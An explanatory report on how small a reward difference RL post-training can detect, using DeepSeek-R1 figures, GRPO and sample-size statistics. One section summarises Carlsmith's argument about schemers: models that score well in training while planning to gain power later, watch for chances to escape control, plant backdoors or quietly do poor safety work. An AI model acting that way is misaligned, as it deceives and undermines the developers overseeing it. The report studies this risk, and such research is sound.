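# The smallest reward difference that RL post-training can detect with realistic numbers of samples

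## Why does it matter how small a reward difference training can detect?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system produces some behaviour, a scoring procedure gives it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models use RL in post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. Scores vary a good deal from one attempt to the next, and a training run contains a limited number of attempts. If two behaviours earn nearly the same score on average, the run may not contain enough evidence to favour the better one. We can use statistics to calculate the smallest difference a run can detect. That number is of some practical interest to anyone who designs training runs, and it matters in AI safety because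 one argument against expecting a certain kind of deceptive model relies on training being sensitive to very small differences in score.

### One step of RL post-training

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives enough figures to follow one training step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Each step began with 32 prompts, which were questions in mathematics, coding or logic, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. The answers differed because a language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to a correct solution on one try and an arithmetic slip on the next. One complete answer with its reward is a rollout, or episode. When the model acts over many turns, for example by running code and reading the output, the whole trajectory counts as one rollout. The number of rollouts for the same prompt is the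 group size, G. Here G was 16, so each step had 32 × 16 = 512 rollouts.

A program then scored the answers. For a mathematics problem, it compared the final result with the known solution, and for a coding problem, it ran the code against test cases. Answers also earned a reward for correct formatting, which the arithmetic below does not include.

A raw reward is a poor guide to what the model should do more of, since almost any approach earns a 1 on an easy question. The algorithm therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt, and the difference is the rollout's advantage. If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. With that mean as the baseline, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm DeepSeek-AI used, subtracts the group mean and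 then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, making the advantages about +1.73 and −0.58 (own calculation). If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that step.

The last part of the step changes the model's weights. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the core of the update in a form that amounts to

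Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

where θ stands for the weights, A for the advantage, and πθ(y | x) for the probability that the model produces answer y to prompt x. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights so that this answer becomes likelier. A positive advantage moves them that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and a larger advantage moves them further. Algorithms built on this rule are policy-gradient methods. In practice they add safeguards, such as a limit on how much any one update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and often a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Then the next step begins with new prompts and fresh answers. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run went through 10,400 steps.

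GRPO and simpler related methods apply the same advantage to every token of an answer, which matters a great deal when reward differences are small. If a correct answer contains two hundred tokens of pointless digression, the update makes the digression more likely, along with the rest of the answer. The digression becomes rarer only if answers with it score lower on average than answers without it, and the run samples enough of both to detect the difference.

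### Human preferences and automatic checks

Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and the reward model scores the rollouts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual assumption behind the fit, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if r₁ is higher by 1, it is about 73%. The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

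Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, replaces the reward model with an automatic check of correctness that usually returns 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues describe this signal as less noisy than human preference but often sparse, because correct answers to hard questions can be rare. Unlike human judges, a checker gives the same answer the same score every time. But the scores of sixteen different answers to one question still vary between 0 and 1, and this variation makes it harder to compare two ways of answering.

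Many models go through both kinds of training. The final RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking (high scores obtained by exploiting flaws in the reward model). Lambert reports that some newer recipes train several specialist models with RL and then merge their skills into one model.

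### Two habits, one part in a thousand apart

A model solving equations might substitute its result back into the equation before answering, or it might reread the question instead. Over the training prompts, its answers pass the check 50.1% of the time with the first behaviour and 50.0% with the second. The reward gap, δ, is the difference in expected reward between two behaviours on the same prompts, so here δ = 0.001.

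With unlimited sampling, the better habit would show the higher pass rate. With a thousand answers of each kind, the expected counts are 501 passes and 500, but chance typically moves each count by about 16. The worse habit would get more passes in roughly 47 of every 100 trials (own calculation), and an update based on one of those trials would shift the model slightly toward the worse habit. The reward variance, σ², measures this scatter. It is the variance of the reward of single rollouts, and it is about 0.25 for a pass-or-fail reward with a pass rate near one half.

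It matters little which of these two habits a model ends up with, but the problem is more serious when the behaviour that earns slightly less reward is a symptom of something developers very much want training to remove.

### The argument about scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training might produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Carlsmith put the probability at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is trained with standard methods. If a schemer does every training task as well as an honest model would, it earns the same rewards, so the rewards cannot be used to distinguish the two.

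A schemer may not do every task quite as well as other models, however, because it has extra work to do. Carlsmith separates this work into three kinds. It has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that scoring well in training serves that goal. It has to check, often and accurately enough, whether the moment has come to escape human control or try to take over, while its developers may be setting traps that look like such moments. It may also choose to undermine its developers in the meantime, for instance by inserting backdoors into code or quietly doing poor work on safety research, which requires planning, cover stories and care not to get caught. Carlsmith expects this third kind to lower its reward the most, partly because a model loses reward directly when it deliberately does poor work that developers can check.

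Carlsmith offers a rough calculation for the first kind alone, using an argument he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It assumes a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps (steps that must happen one after another) per input. It also assumes that deciding to aim for reward takes at least ten of those steps, and that the model does no useful work on the task until it has decided. Scheming then uses about 0.1% of the compute that could have gone into earning reward. Carlsmith compares this with the main advantage that schemers might have, a goal that takes less of the network to store, and estimates that saving at no more than 0.0001% of the parameters. On that comparison, the disadvantage of scheming looks larger than the advantage.

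The true overhead could be well above or below 0.1%. Within the set-up, 0.1% is a minimum, since it divides at least ten steps by at most 10,000. A shallower network would raise it. Carlsmith mentions that GPT-4 supposedly has about 120 layers, and with the same ratio of steps to layers the share would be about 0.8% (own calculation). But he also lists reasons why the calculation might not apply. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, feed its own output back in as further input, or keep the conclusion in some form of memory so that it doesn't have to decide again each time. These doubts are stronger for present-day reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and later 65,536, with a pass through the network for each one. A decision that the model makes once and then carries along would add only a tiny fraction of 0.1%, though checking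 for opportunities is harder to do just once. It therefore seems best to treat 0.1% as a round number worth testing.

Whether training responds to a reward difference this small affects how likely it is to produce schemers. Carlsmith's strongest reason to expect schemers is a counting argument. Very many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while the goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. His main reply is that selection can overcome even a lopsided ratio. He illustrates this with an invented ratio of 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of candidates, a hundred extra steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and a large run has far more steps than that. The illustration assumes that each step selects reliably, which is far from obvious when the difference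 in reward is a tenth of a percentage point and a step contains 512 rollouts.

### Slack

Carlsmith uses the word "slack" for the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. An argument from a 0.1% saving in compute assumes that training has little slack, and Carlsmith himself is not sure that it does. Differences this small, he writes, could easily be "in the noise" relative to such things as how much scratchpad space a model gets or how early its developers stop training. He tentatively suggests that RL fine-tuning has more slack than pretraining, and that developers might reduce slack by training longer and on more data.

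They have since moved in that direction. Lambert puts the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. He also reports that by 2026 a single experimental run in research on scaling RL could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A 2023 judgement about slack therefore needs checking against the sample counts of later runs.

Carlsmith concedes that he has no good way of making slack much more precise, but the part that comes from limited sampling can be calculated from δ, σ² and the number of rollouts. A training run cannot select reliably on reward against a behaviour whose reward gap is too small to detect from its rollouts. Early stopping, weak exploration or a penalty for drifting from the reference model can add more slack.

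This limit applies only if extra reasoning counts against a schemer by lowering its reward. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways it could count against a schemer, "contributors to reward" and "extra criteria". In the first, the reasoning uses up capacity, so the model does slightly worse on its tasks and training selects against it because it gets less reward. In the second, the schemer gets exactly as much reward as its rivals, but the optimiser has an inductive bias, meaning a built-in tendency, towards networks that compute their answers in fewer steps. Such a bias would act even if no rollout scored lower, so counting rollouts can't provide evidence for or against it.

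### The question in numbers

Whether a run can detect such a small loss of reward depends on the reward gap δ, the reward variance σ², and the number of rollouts N. For the two equation-solving habits, δ is 0.001 and σ² is 0.25. A reward model uses a different scale, on which a gap of 0.001 could be large or small, so δ has to be judged relative to σ. For a schemer, δ is also uncertain, because spending 0.1% of compute on something else does not necessarily lower reward by 0.1%.

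Some rollouts also have to show the behaviour, and q is the fraction that do. If q is 1%, a step of 512 rollouts contains about five examples to compare with the rest, and if q is zero there are none, however large the reward difference would have been.

The minimum detectable gap is the smallest reward difference δ that N rollouts are enough to detect at a stated error rate. If σ² is 0.25 and half of all rollouts show the behaviour, is this gap above or below 0.001 for the 512 rollouts in one DeepSeek-R1-Zero step, and for the rollouts in all 10,400 steps combined?

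## How many episodes does it take to tell two behaviours apart?

Comparing two behaviours by their rewards is the same statistical problem as comparing two drugs by their patients' outcomes. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018), a guide to planning clinical studies, lists four things a researcher must settle before choosing a sample size: the smallest difference worth detecting, the variance of the outcome, and two tolerated error rates. The same method works for rollouts, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies it to the test scores of language models.

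### The formula, step by step

Suppose a run has N rollouts. A share q of them show behaviour A, the rest show behaviour B, and single rewards have variance σ² in both groups. The average of n independent rewards has variance σ²/n, because lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel. The average for A rests on qN rollouts and the average for B on (1 − q)N, and the variance of the difference between them is the sum of the two variances:

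σ²/(qN) + σ²/((1 − q)N) = σ²/(N q(1 − q))

The square root of this variance, σ/√(N q(1 − q)), is the standard error (SE), the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one. If each behaviour appears in half the rollouts, the standard error is 2σ/√N. For a pass-or-fail reward at a 50% pass rate, σ is 0.5 and this becomes 1/√N, so a million rollouts give a standard error of 0.001.

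Even if the two behaviours earn the same average reward, the measured difference will be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction, 5% of the time. An analyst who accepts only differences above this threshold as real therefore has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Power is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would fall short of the threshold half the time, for a power of 50%. To clear it 80% of the time, the true gap has to sit another 0.84 standard errors higher. The smallest gap that passes both requirements is thus δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE, and solving for N gives

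N = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / (δ² q(1 − q)) ≈ 7.85 σ² / (δ² q(1 − q))

With equal shares, this is about 31.4σ²/δ². For a 0/1 reward at a 50% pass rate, it is about 7.85/δ².

Hickey and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical trial in which watermelon extract lowers blood pressure by 7 points. Patients vary with a standard deviation of 10, so the effect is 0.7 standard deviations, and 33 patients per group are enough to detect it. The two equation-solving habits differ by 0.001 on a reward with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is 0.002 standard deviations. This effect is 350 times smaller, so detecting it takes about 350², or roughly 120,000, times as many observations (own calculation). The formula also applies to reward models because the difference and the standard deviation matter only through their ratio, δ/σ.

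The error rates are conventions. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual 80% power to a judgement that a false alarm is about four times as serious as a miss. That judgement need not apply to RL training, and whether training needs anything like a significance test is a separate question. The convention is still useful as a fixed standard for comparison.

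### From gaps to rollouts and back

The table applies the formula to a 0/1 reward at a 50% pass rate. All its figures are own calculations.

| Reward gap δ | Rollouts for a 5% test with 80% power, equal shares | Rollouts at which δ equals one standard error, equal shares | Rollouts for a 5% test with 80% power, behaviour in 1% of rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 785 | 100 | 19,800 |
| 0.01 | 78,500 | 10,000 | 1.98 million |
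| 0.001 | 7.85 million | 1 million | 198 million |
| 0.0001 | 785 million | 100 million | 19.8 billion |

Each tenfold reduction in the gap between two behaviours multiplies the number of episodes needed to detect it by a hundred. At the 512 episodes per step used in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, a gap of ten percentage points would be detectable within two steps, while a gap of a tenth of a point would take about 15,300 steps (own calculation).

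Turned around, the formula gives the minimum detectable gap for a run of a given size:

δ_min = 2.80 σ/√(N q(1 − q))

If each behaviour appears in half of the N episodes, the smallest detectable gap is 5.60σ/√N, or 2.80/√N for a 0/1 reward at a 50% pass rate. One R1-Zero step could therefore detect a gap of about 0.12. All 10,400 steps together, about 5.3 million rollouts, could detect a gap of about 0.0012, slightly more than the 0.001 difference between the two habits (own calculations). The second figure is only a first estimate, because it assumes that the pass rate and the shares stay at one half throughout and that no other change in the model alters the gap.

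A looser standard is the one-standard-error gap, 2σ/√N at equal shares. If the true gap is this large, the measured difference has the right sign 84% of the time. The minimum detectable gap is 2.8 times as large. For the whole R1-Zero run, with 5.3 million rollouts, the one-standard-error gap would be about 0.0004. A true gap of 0.001 in that run would pass the 5% test only about 64% of the time, but the better behaviour would have the higher average about 99% of the time (own calculations).

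When the true gap is far below the minimum detectable gap, even a statistically significant result is misleading. Naqvi and colleagues warn that when an underpowered study finds an effect, it tends to exaggerate it. In a single step of 512 rollouts, the measured difference between the two habits has to exceed about 0.087 to be significant. If the true gap is 0.001, any significant result would overstate its size at least 87-fold, and about 47% of significant results would favour the worse habit (own calculation).

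### When the behaviour is rare

The factor q(1 − q) is largest when both behaviours are equally common. It is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.0099 at q = 0.01, so telling the behaviours apart takes about 25 times as many rollouts when one of them appears in 1% of rollouts as when each appears in half.

Rare behaviours take more rollouts to compare because examples of them seldom appear. When two behaviours are equally common, detecting a reward gap of 0.001 takes about 3.9 million rollouts of each. When one of them appears in only one rollout in a hundred, about 2 million examples of it are enough, because the average reward of the common one is known almost exactly. But collecting those examples takes 198 million rollouts (own calculations). In groups of 16, about 85% of the groups would contain no example of the rare behaviour, so they would provide no comparison between the two.

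For a run of fixed size, the minimum detectable gap is five times as large when a behaviour appears in 1% of rollouts as when it appears in 50%, and nearly 16 times as large when it appears in 0.1%. Training that gradually suppresses a behaviour therefore has less and less evidence for suppressing it further. The formula is symmetrical, so a behaviour that appears in 99% of rollouts is as hard to assess as one that appears in 1%, because few rollouts lack it.

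### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The formula assumes that the model chooses between behaviours at random, regardless of the prompt. A real model may reread the question more often when it is hard. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 40% and half a pass rate of 60%, and the model rereads on 51% of the hard ones and 49% of the easy ones. Pooling all the answers would make rereading appear to lower the pass rate by 0.004 even if it had no effect (own calculation). This error is four times the gap of interest, and more rollouts don't reduce it.

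Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the effect of differences in prompt difficulty. GRPO does this when it subtracts the group mean. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* likewise recommends comparing two models by giving them the same questions and analysing the differences question by question. Pairing the scores this way reduces noise as well as bias, because a question's difficulty affects both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. In one of the paper's examples, where the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

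The number of questions needed, in that paper's notation, is

n = 7.85 (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

where K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question from A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are the within-question variances, and ω² is the variance of the true gap from one question to the next. More answers per question reduce the second and third terms but leave ω² alone. In an example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6 (own calculation).

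For RL with groups of 16, ω² probably matters little. If a habit raises the pass rate by about five percentage points on half the prompts and lowers it by nearly as much on the rest, ω² is about 0.0025. With eight answers of each kind per prompt and a within-prompt variance of 0.25, the other two terms add up to 0.0625, so the variation between prompts raises the required number of episodes by only 4% (own calculation). With a hundred answers of each kind per prompt, the increase would be 50%.

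### Could a cleverer method need fewer?

The analysis so far fixes the number of rollouts in advance and compares averages. A better procedure might stop as soon as the evidence is clear, or sample one behaviour more often than the other. The field of best-arm identification studies such procedures. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, explain that the name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a player facing several machines wants to know which has the highest average payout. With two options, the problem is A/B testing, which companies use to choose between versions of a website. In the fixed-budget setting, the number of samples is given and the aim is to minimise the probability of a wrong choice. In the fixed-confidence setting, the tolerated risk of error is given and the procedure determines when to stop.

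*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) proves a lower limit on the number of episodes any procedure needs in the fixed-confidence setting. The proof compares the real situation, in which A is better by δ, with a hypothetical one in which both averages have moved to the midpoint and B is very slightly ahead. A procedure with error risk ε has to name A with probability at least 1 − ε in the first situation and at most ε in the second. It can do so only if the two situations produce sufficiently different data.

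The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures that difference as the average amount of evidence per sample for the true situation over the invented one. When rewards follow a bell curve with variance σ², shifting an average by x produces x²/(2σ²) units of evidence per sample. These units are nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Each average moves by only δ/2, so each sample contributes δ²/(8σ²). The total has to reach at least ln(1/(2.4ε)), and therefore

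expected N ≥ (8σ²/δ²) × ln(1/(2.4ε))

The number of rollouts needed to tell two behaviours apart again scales as 1/δ², where δ is the gap between their mean rewards. With a 5% risk of error, the minimum is about 17σ²/δ², where σ² is the reward variance. For a gap of 0.001 and a variance of 0.25, that is about 4.2 million rollouts (own calculation).

This is lower than the 7.85 million in the table because the two procedures have different requirements. The standard test can end without naming a winner, and when the true gap is δ it names the wrong one only about once in a million trials. A best-arm procedure must always name a winner and may be wrong 5% of the time. A fixed-size comparison that names whichever behaviour has the higher average can also meet that second requirement, using about 10.8σ²/δ², or 2.7 million, rollouts (own calculation).

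This simple comparison can use fewer samples than a proven lower limit because whoever chose its size knew that the gap was at least 0.001, and it has to be reliable only for gaps of that size or more. The limit applies to procedures whose guarantee holds for every possible gap, however small. Such a procedure has to keep sampling until it can rule out that B is slightly ahead. In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues found that it usually needs about twice as many samples as a fixed-size comparison with the same error rate.

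Fewer samples are needed if an analyst knows both averages exactly and is unsure only which belongs to which behaviour. A sequential test that Abraham Wald analysed in 1945 then needs about (2σ²/δ²) × ln(1/ε) samples on average. The constant falls from 8 to 2 because the alternative is now a complete swap, in which each average moves by δ instead of δ/2, so each sample provides four times as much evidence. For the gap of 0.001, the test needs roughly 1.5 million rollouts at a 5% risk (own calculation). A training run does not start with that knowledge. Even if it did, the most favourable method would need only about five times fewer samples than the standard test, whereas moving from a gap of 0.01 to one of 0.001 multiplies the number by a hundred with any of the methods.

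Choosing how often to sample each behaviour does not help much either. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that equal sampling is optimal or close to it for 0/1 rewards, and for normally distributed rewards with equal variances. When the variances differ, it is best to sample each behaviour in proportion to its standard deviation, but this reduces the number of episodes needed by at most half. *Optimal Best Arm Identification in Two-Armed Bandits with a Fixed Budget* (2022) describes a strategy that attains the theoretical limit as the gap approaches zero, even when it has to estimate the standard deviations as it samples. RL post-training usually has less control over sampling than these procedures, because the current model determines how often each behaviour appears.

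Only low variance avoids the need for a hundred times as many samples when the gap is ten times smaller. Lu, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Variance-Dependent Best Arm Identification*, showed that for rewards between 0 and 1 the necessary number of samples grows as σ²/δ² + 1/δ, where σ² is the variance and δ is the gap, apart from constants and the error rate. If the variance is small enough, the second term dominates and a tenfold smaller gap requires only ten times as many samples. At a variance of 0.25 and a gap of 0.001, however, the first term is 250,000 and the second is 1,000. They also discuss how not knowing the gap in advance adds a term that grows as ln ln(1/δ). This term is about 1.9 at a gap of 0.001 and grows so slowly that it hardly affects the comparison.

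### How much does one reward reveal?

For 0/1 rewards, Kaufmann and colleagues approximate the evidence from one rollout as δ²/(8p(1 − p)), where δ is the reward gap and p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of one half, this is δ²/2. If the gap is 0.001, each rollout provides about 0.0000005 nats of evidence that the gap exists, so it takes about 1.4 million rollouts to accumulate one bit (own calculation).

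A more general argument, now a common reason to doubt how much RL can teach a model, is that rewards carry little information. The philosopher Toby Ord makes it in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, every token provides information, up to 16 bits at first and perhaps 3 bits later, when the model can already predict most of the text. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit and arrives only at the end of the episode. With reasoning chains of more than 10,000 tokens, that is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, and on long agentic tasks it could be less than one bit per million.

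A pass/fail result carries a full bit of information only when the model passes half the time. If the model passes 1% or 99% of the time, the result is easy to predict and carries about 0.08 bits on average (own calculation).

Ord calls these figures ceilings, since a model may learn less from either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the ceiling for RL. He accepts that RL has produced impressive results, but suggests that it teaches narrow skills in depth and contributes less to general ability.

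A stronger reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use for any particular task. Ord gives the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The reward is only about success at the task. A model that has already learned language, mathematics and programming may need only a small adjustment to use them well, and a few relevant bits can be enough for that. This seems a good explanation of how RL can improve a model quickly despite the low ceiling.

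Neither argument helps much with small gaps. Ord's ceiling allows up to 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million rollouts, and the standard test for one habit requires fewer than six bits of evidence (own calculation), but each reward contributes less than a millionth of a bit to that test. The reply does not remove this difficulty, because a reward can be entirely about whether an answer was correct and still carry almost no information about whether checking the result is better than rereading the question. The outcome depends far more on how hard the problem was and whether the model made a slip elsewhere.

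Each reward is evidence about every habit in the answer, so a run doesn't need to divide its rollouts among habits. If habits vary independently, the same 7.85 million rollouts can test a thousand of them. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, about 50 of a thousand habits that have no effect on reward would appear to have one. Keeping the chance of even one such error at or below 5% requires a stricter threshold, which roughly triples the number of rollouts needed to detect a gap of 0.001, to 24 million (own calculation).

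Counting bits per episode can be misleading. A reward carries less information at a 99% pass rate than at 50%, but a gap of a given size is easier to detect at 99% because the variance is lower. Detecting a gap of 0.001 takes about 311,000 rollouts at 99%, compared with 7.85 million at 50%. However, at 99% a gap of 0.001 is a large effect, equal to a tenth of all failures. A habit that multiplies the odds of passing by a fixed factor, and raises the pass rate by 0.001 at 50%, would raise it by only about 0.00004 at 99%, and detecting it would take about 198 million rollouts (own calculations). Easy prompts therefore make rewards less noisy, but they can shrink the gap even faster.

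## How noisy are the rewards in practice?

Most of the thresholds so far assume a reward variance of 0.25, the maximum for a 0/1 reward. At a pass rate of p the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The noise in a real run therefore depends on the mix of pass rates across the training prompts and on how much of the variance the algorithm removes.

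### Variance within and between prompts

Suppose a model passes half of its training prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its overall pass rate is 50%, so the reward of a rollout for a randomly chosen prompt has a variance of 0.25. Much of this comes from the choice of prompt. The two pass rates lie 0.4 above and 0.4 below the average, which makes the between-prompt variance 0.4² = 0.16. The remaining 0.09 is within-prompt variance, the spread among answers to one prompt. In general,

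total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

A baseline can remove the between-prompt part of the variance. Subtracting each prompt's exact pass rate would leave a variance of 0.09. No baseline that depends only on the prompt can go lower, because the rest comes from random variation between the model's attempts at the same prompt. The number of rollouts needed is proportional to the variance, so this perfect baseline would cut the number needed by 64%, from 7.85 million to 2.83 million for a gap of 0.001 (own calculation).

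### What a small group costs

Real algorithms have to estimate the pass rate from a few answers. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, show that the average squared advantage equals the within-prompt variance plus the squared error of the baseline. In the leave-one-out method, the baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other G − 1 answers to the same prompt. That mean has a variance of σ²/(G − 1), where σ² is the within-prompt variance, so the variance of the advantage is

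σ² + σ²/(G − 1) = σ² × G/(G − 1)

The factor is 2 for groups of two answers per prompt, 1.33 for groups of four and 1.07 for groups of sixteen. It also multiplies the number of rollouts needed to detect a gap. When two behaviours are equally common, half of the groups of two contain the same behaviour twice and so provide no comparison.

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group of G answers, including the answer being scored. Including that answer multiplies the advantages by (G − 1)/G, which shrinks the signal and the noise equally, so it doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed (own calculation).

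Zeng and colleagues reduce the variance of the advantage by blending the prompt's own mean with the mean of the whole batch. The batch mean gets more weight when groups are small or when prompts differ little in difficulty. In the 90%/10% example, the best blend lowers the variance from 0.18 to about 0.15 for groups of two, but makes almost no difference for groups of sixteen (own calculation). They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model for 500 steps on grade-school mathematics, with 64 questions per step. Averaged over five repeats, the blended baseline reached 55.2% accuracy with two answers per question, 57.3% with four and 58.9% with eight. It beat the best of five other baselines by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points each time. Larger groups also meant more rollouts, so better baselines alone don't explain the rise from 55.2% to 58.9%.

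### Groups in which every answer scores the same

Groups whose answers all pass or all fail have zero advantages, so they add neither signal nor reward noise to the update. The probability of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate and G is the number of answers in the group. With sixteen answers, this probability is negligible at a pass rate of 50%, but rises to 19% at a pass rate of 90% and 85% at 99% (own calculation).

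Such a group can still change the model. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by within-prompt reward variance and measured how much each part of the training objective contributed to the gradient. The reward's contribution grew with the variance, while the contribution from two common extra terms, a penalty for drifting from the reference model and a bonus for varied output, was about the same for all prompts. These extra terms dominated the update on prompts with almost no reward variance.

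Prompts of this kind are common. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 1,000 problems from DAPO-17k, a widely used set of mathematics questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters failed all 50 attempts on about 34% of the problems, and one with 7 billion parameters failed all 50 on 25.8%. A model with a true pass rate of 2% on a problem would still fail 50 times in a row 36% of the time (own calculation), so 50 failures don't prove that the model can't solve it.

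If the smaller model really had no chance on 34% of its prompts, rollouts on those prompts could not help detect a reward gap. Suppose two behaviours differ in reward by 0.001 on the other prompts, with a variance of 0.25. Detecting that gap would take 7.85 million rollouts on the solvable prompts, and therefore 11.9 million in total (own calculation). Averaging both the gap and the variance over all prompts gives the same total. Subtracting the uniform groups as well would count the unsolvable prompts twice.

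Discarding uniform groups after sampling them adds no evidence, since their advantages were zero anyway. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples extra prompts to fill each batch with mixed groups. This keeps the number of useful rollouts per update steady, but generating the discarded rollouts still takes compute. To save rollouts, an algorithm has to identify unpromising prompts before sampling a full group.

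### Signal at extreme pass rates

Zhang and colleagues derived a limit on how informative a prompt can be. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the average gradient for a prompt, divided by the variance of the gradient estimate. This concerns the whole update to the weights, not one habit. For groups of at least three answers and pass rates below 25% or above 75%, they prove that

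signal-to-noise ratio < 4G × p(1 − p)

The proof starts from k, the number of correct answers in a group of G. Given k, the expected update is proportional to k(G − k), the number of ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 24 contains no correct answer 79% of the time and so produces no update. The remaining groups produce updates several times larger than the average, and this variation is itself noise. A tighter bound within the proof limits the ratio for 24 answers to at most 3.3 at a pass rate of 10% and 0.25 at 1% (own calculation). Zhang and colleagues conclude on the project's web page that, on very hard prompts, usefulness per unit of compute is at most the pass rate.

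Zhang and colleagues therefore screen each prompt with a few answers, typically four to eight, and generate more only if some are right and some wrong, for a total of 24. They report that this reached target accuracies two to six times faster in wall-clock time, though the individual comparisons range from 1.1 to 6.1 times and average 3.3.

Since 5 September 2025, the preprint has carried an authors' notice that it contains an unspecified issue under investigation and that its results and conclusions may change. The bound follows from standard properties of the binomial distribution and holds when derived again (own calculation), so the speed-ups call for more caution than the bound does.

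### Why a quiet prompt can be a poor detector

A habit that multiplies the odds of passing by a fixed factor is harder to detect on nearly solved prompts. Rewards are less noisy there, but the difference in pass rate that the habit makes shrinks faster than the noise does. The number of rollouts needed grows as 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the pass rate.

Some other behaviours lower the reward most on prompts that the model usually solves. Suppose extra reasoning makes 0.1% of answers run past the length limit and fail, whatever the prompt. Nearly all of those answers would otherwise have passed if the model almost always solves the prompt, but most would have failed anyway if it rarely does.

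The table compares the two cases. The habit in the third column multiplies the odds of passing by 1.004, a gap of 0.001 at a 50% pass rate. The figures are this report's own calculations for the standard test with equal shares, and they leave out the small effect of a finite group.

| Pass rate | Within-prompt variance | Rollouts needed: habit changes the odds by 0.4% | Rollouts needed: habit spoils 0.1% of answers |
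|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 21.8 million | 283 million |
| 50% | 0.25 | 7.85 million | 31.4 million |
| 90% | 0.09 | 21.8 million | 3.5 million |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 198 million | 317,000 |

Prompts of medium difficulty are best for detecting the habit that changes the odds, but nearly solved prompts are far better for detecting the habit that spoils answers at random. This is true even though, at a 99% pass rate, most groups of sixteen answers all get the same reward, because the few groups with a failure provide the evidence.

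GRPO's last step complicates this, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Any group with both passing and failing answers therefore has the same spread of advantages, however easy the prompt, so even a nearly solved prompt adds noise once an answer fails. If one answer in sixteen fails, for example, its advantage is −3.87 (own calculation). Zeng and colleagues cite work that found this division biases the training objective without improving results, and they leave it out of their main experiments.

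### Spending rollouts on prompts with varied results

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more elaborate form of screening called Pilot-Commit. In the version with 64 answers per prompt, each step first samples 16 pilot answers to each of 384 prompts. The algorithm keeps prompts with a pilot pass rate between 12.5% and 75%, selects 128 of them for 48 more answers each, and trains on all 64 answers to each selected prompt. It defers harder prompts to a later pass through the data and permanently removes prompts with a perfect pilot score.

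The range is lopsided because training raises pass rates. A hard prompt that the model occasionally solves is likely to move toward a 50% pass rate, while an easy one moves further above it.

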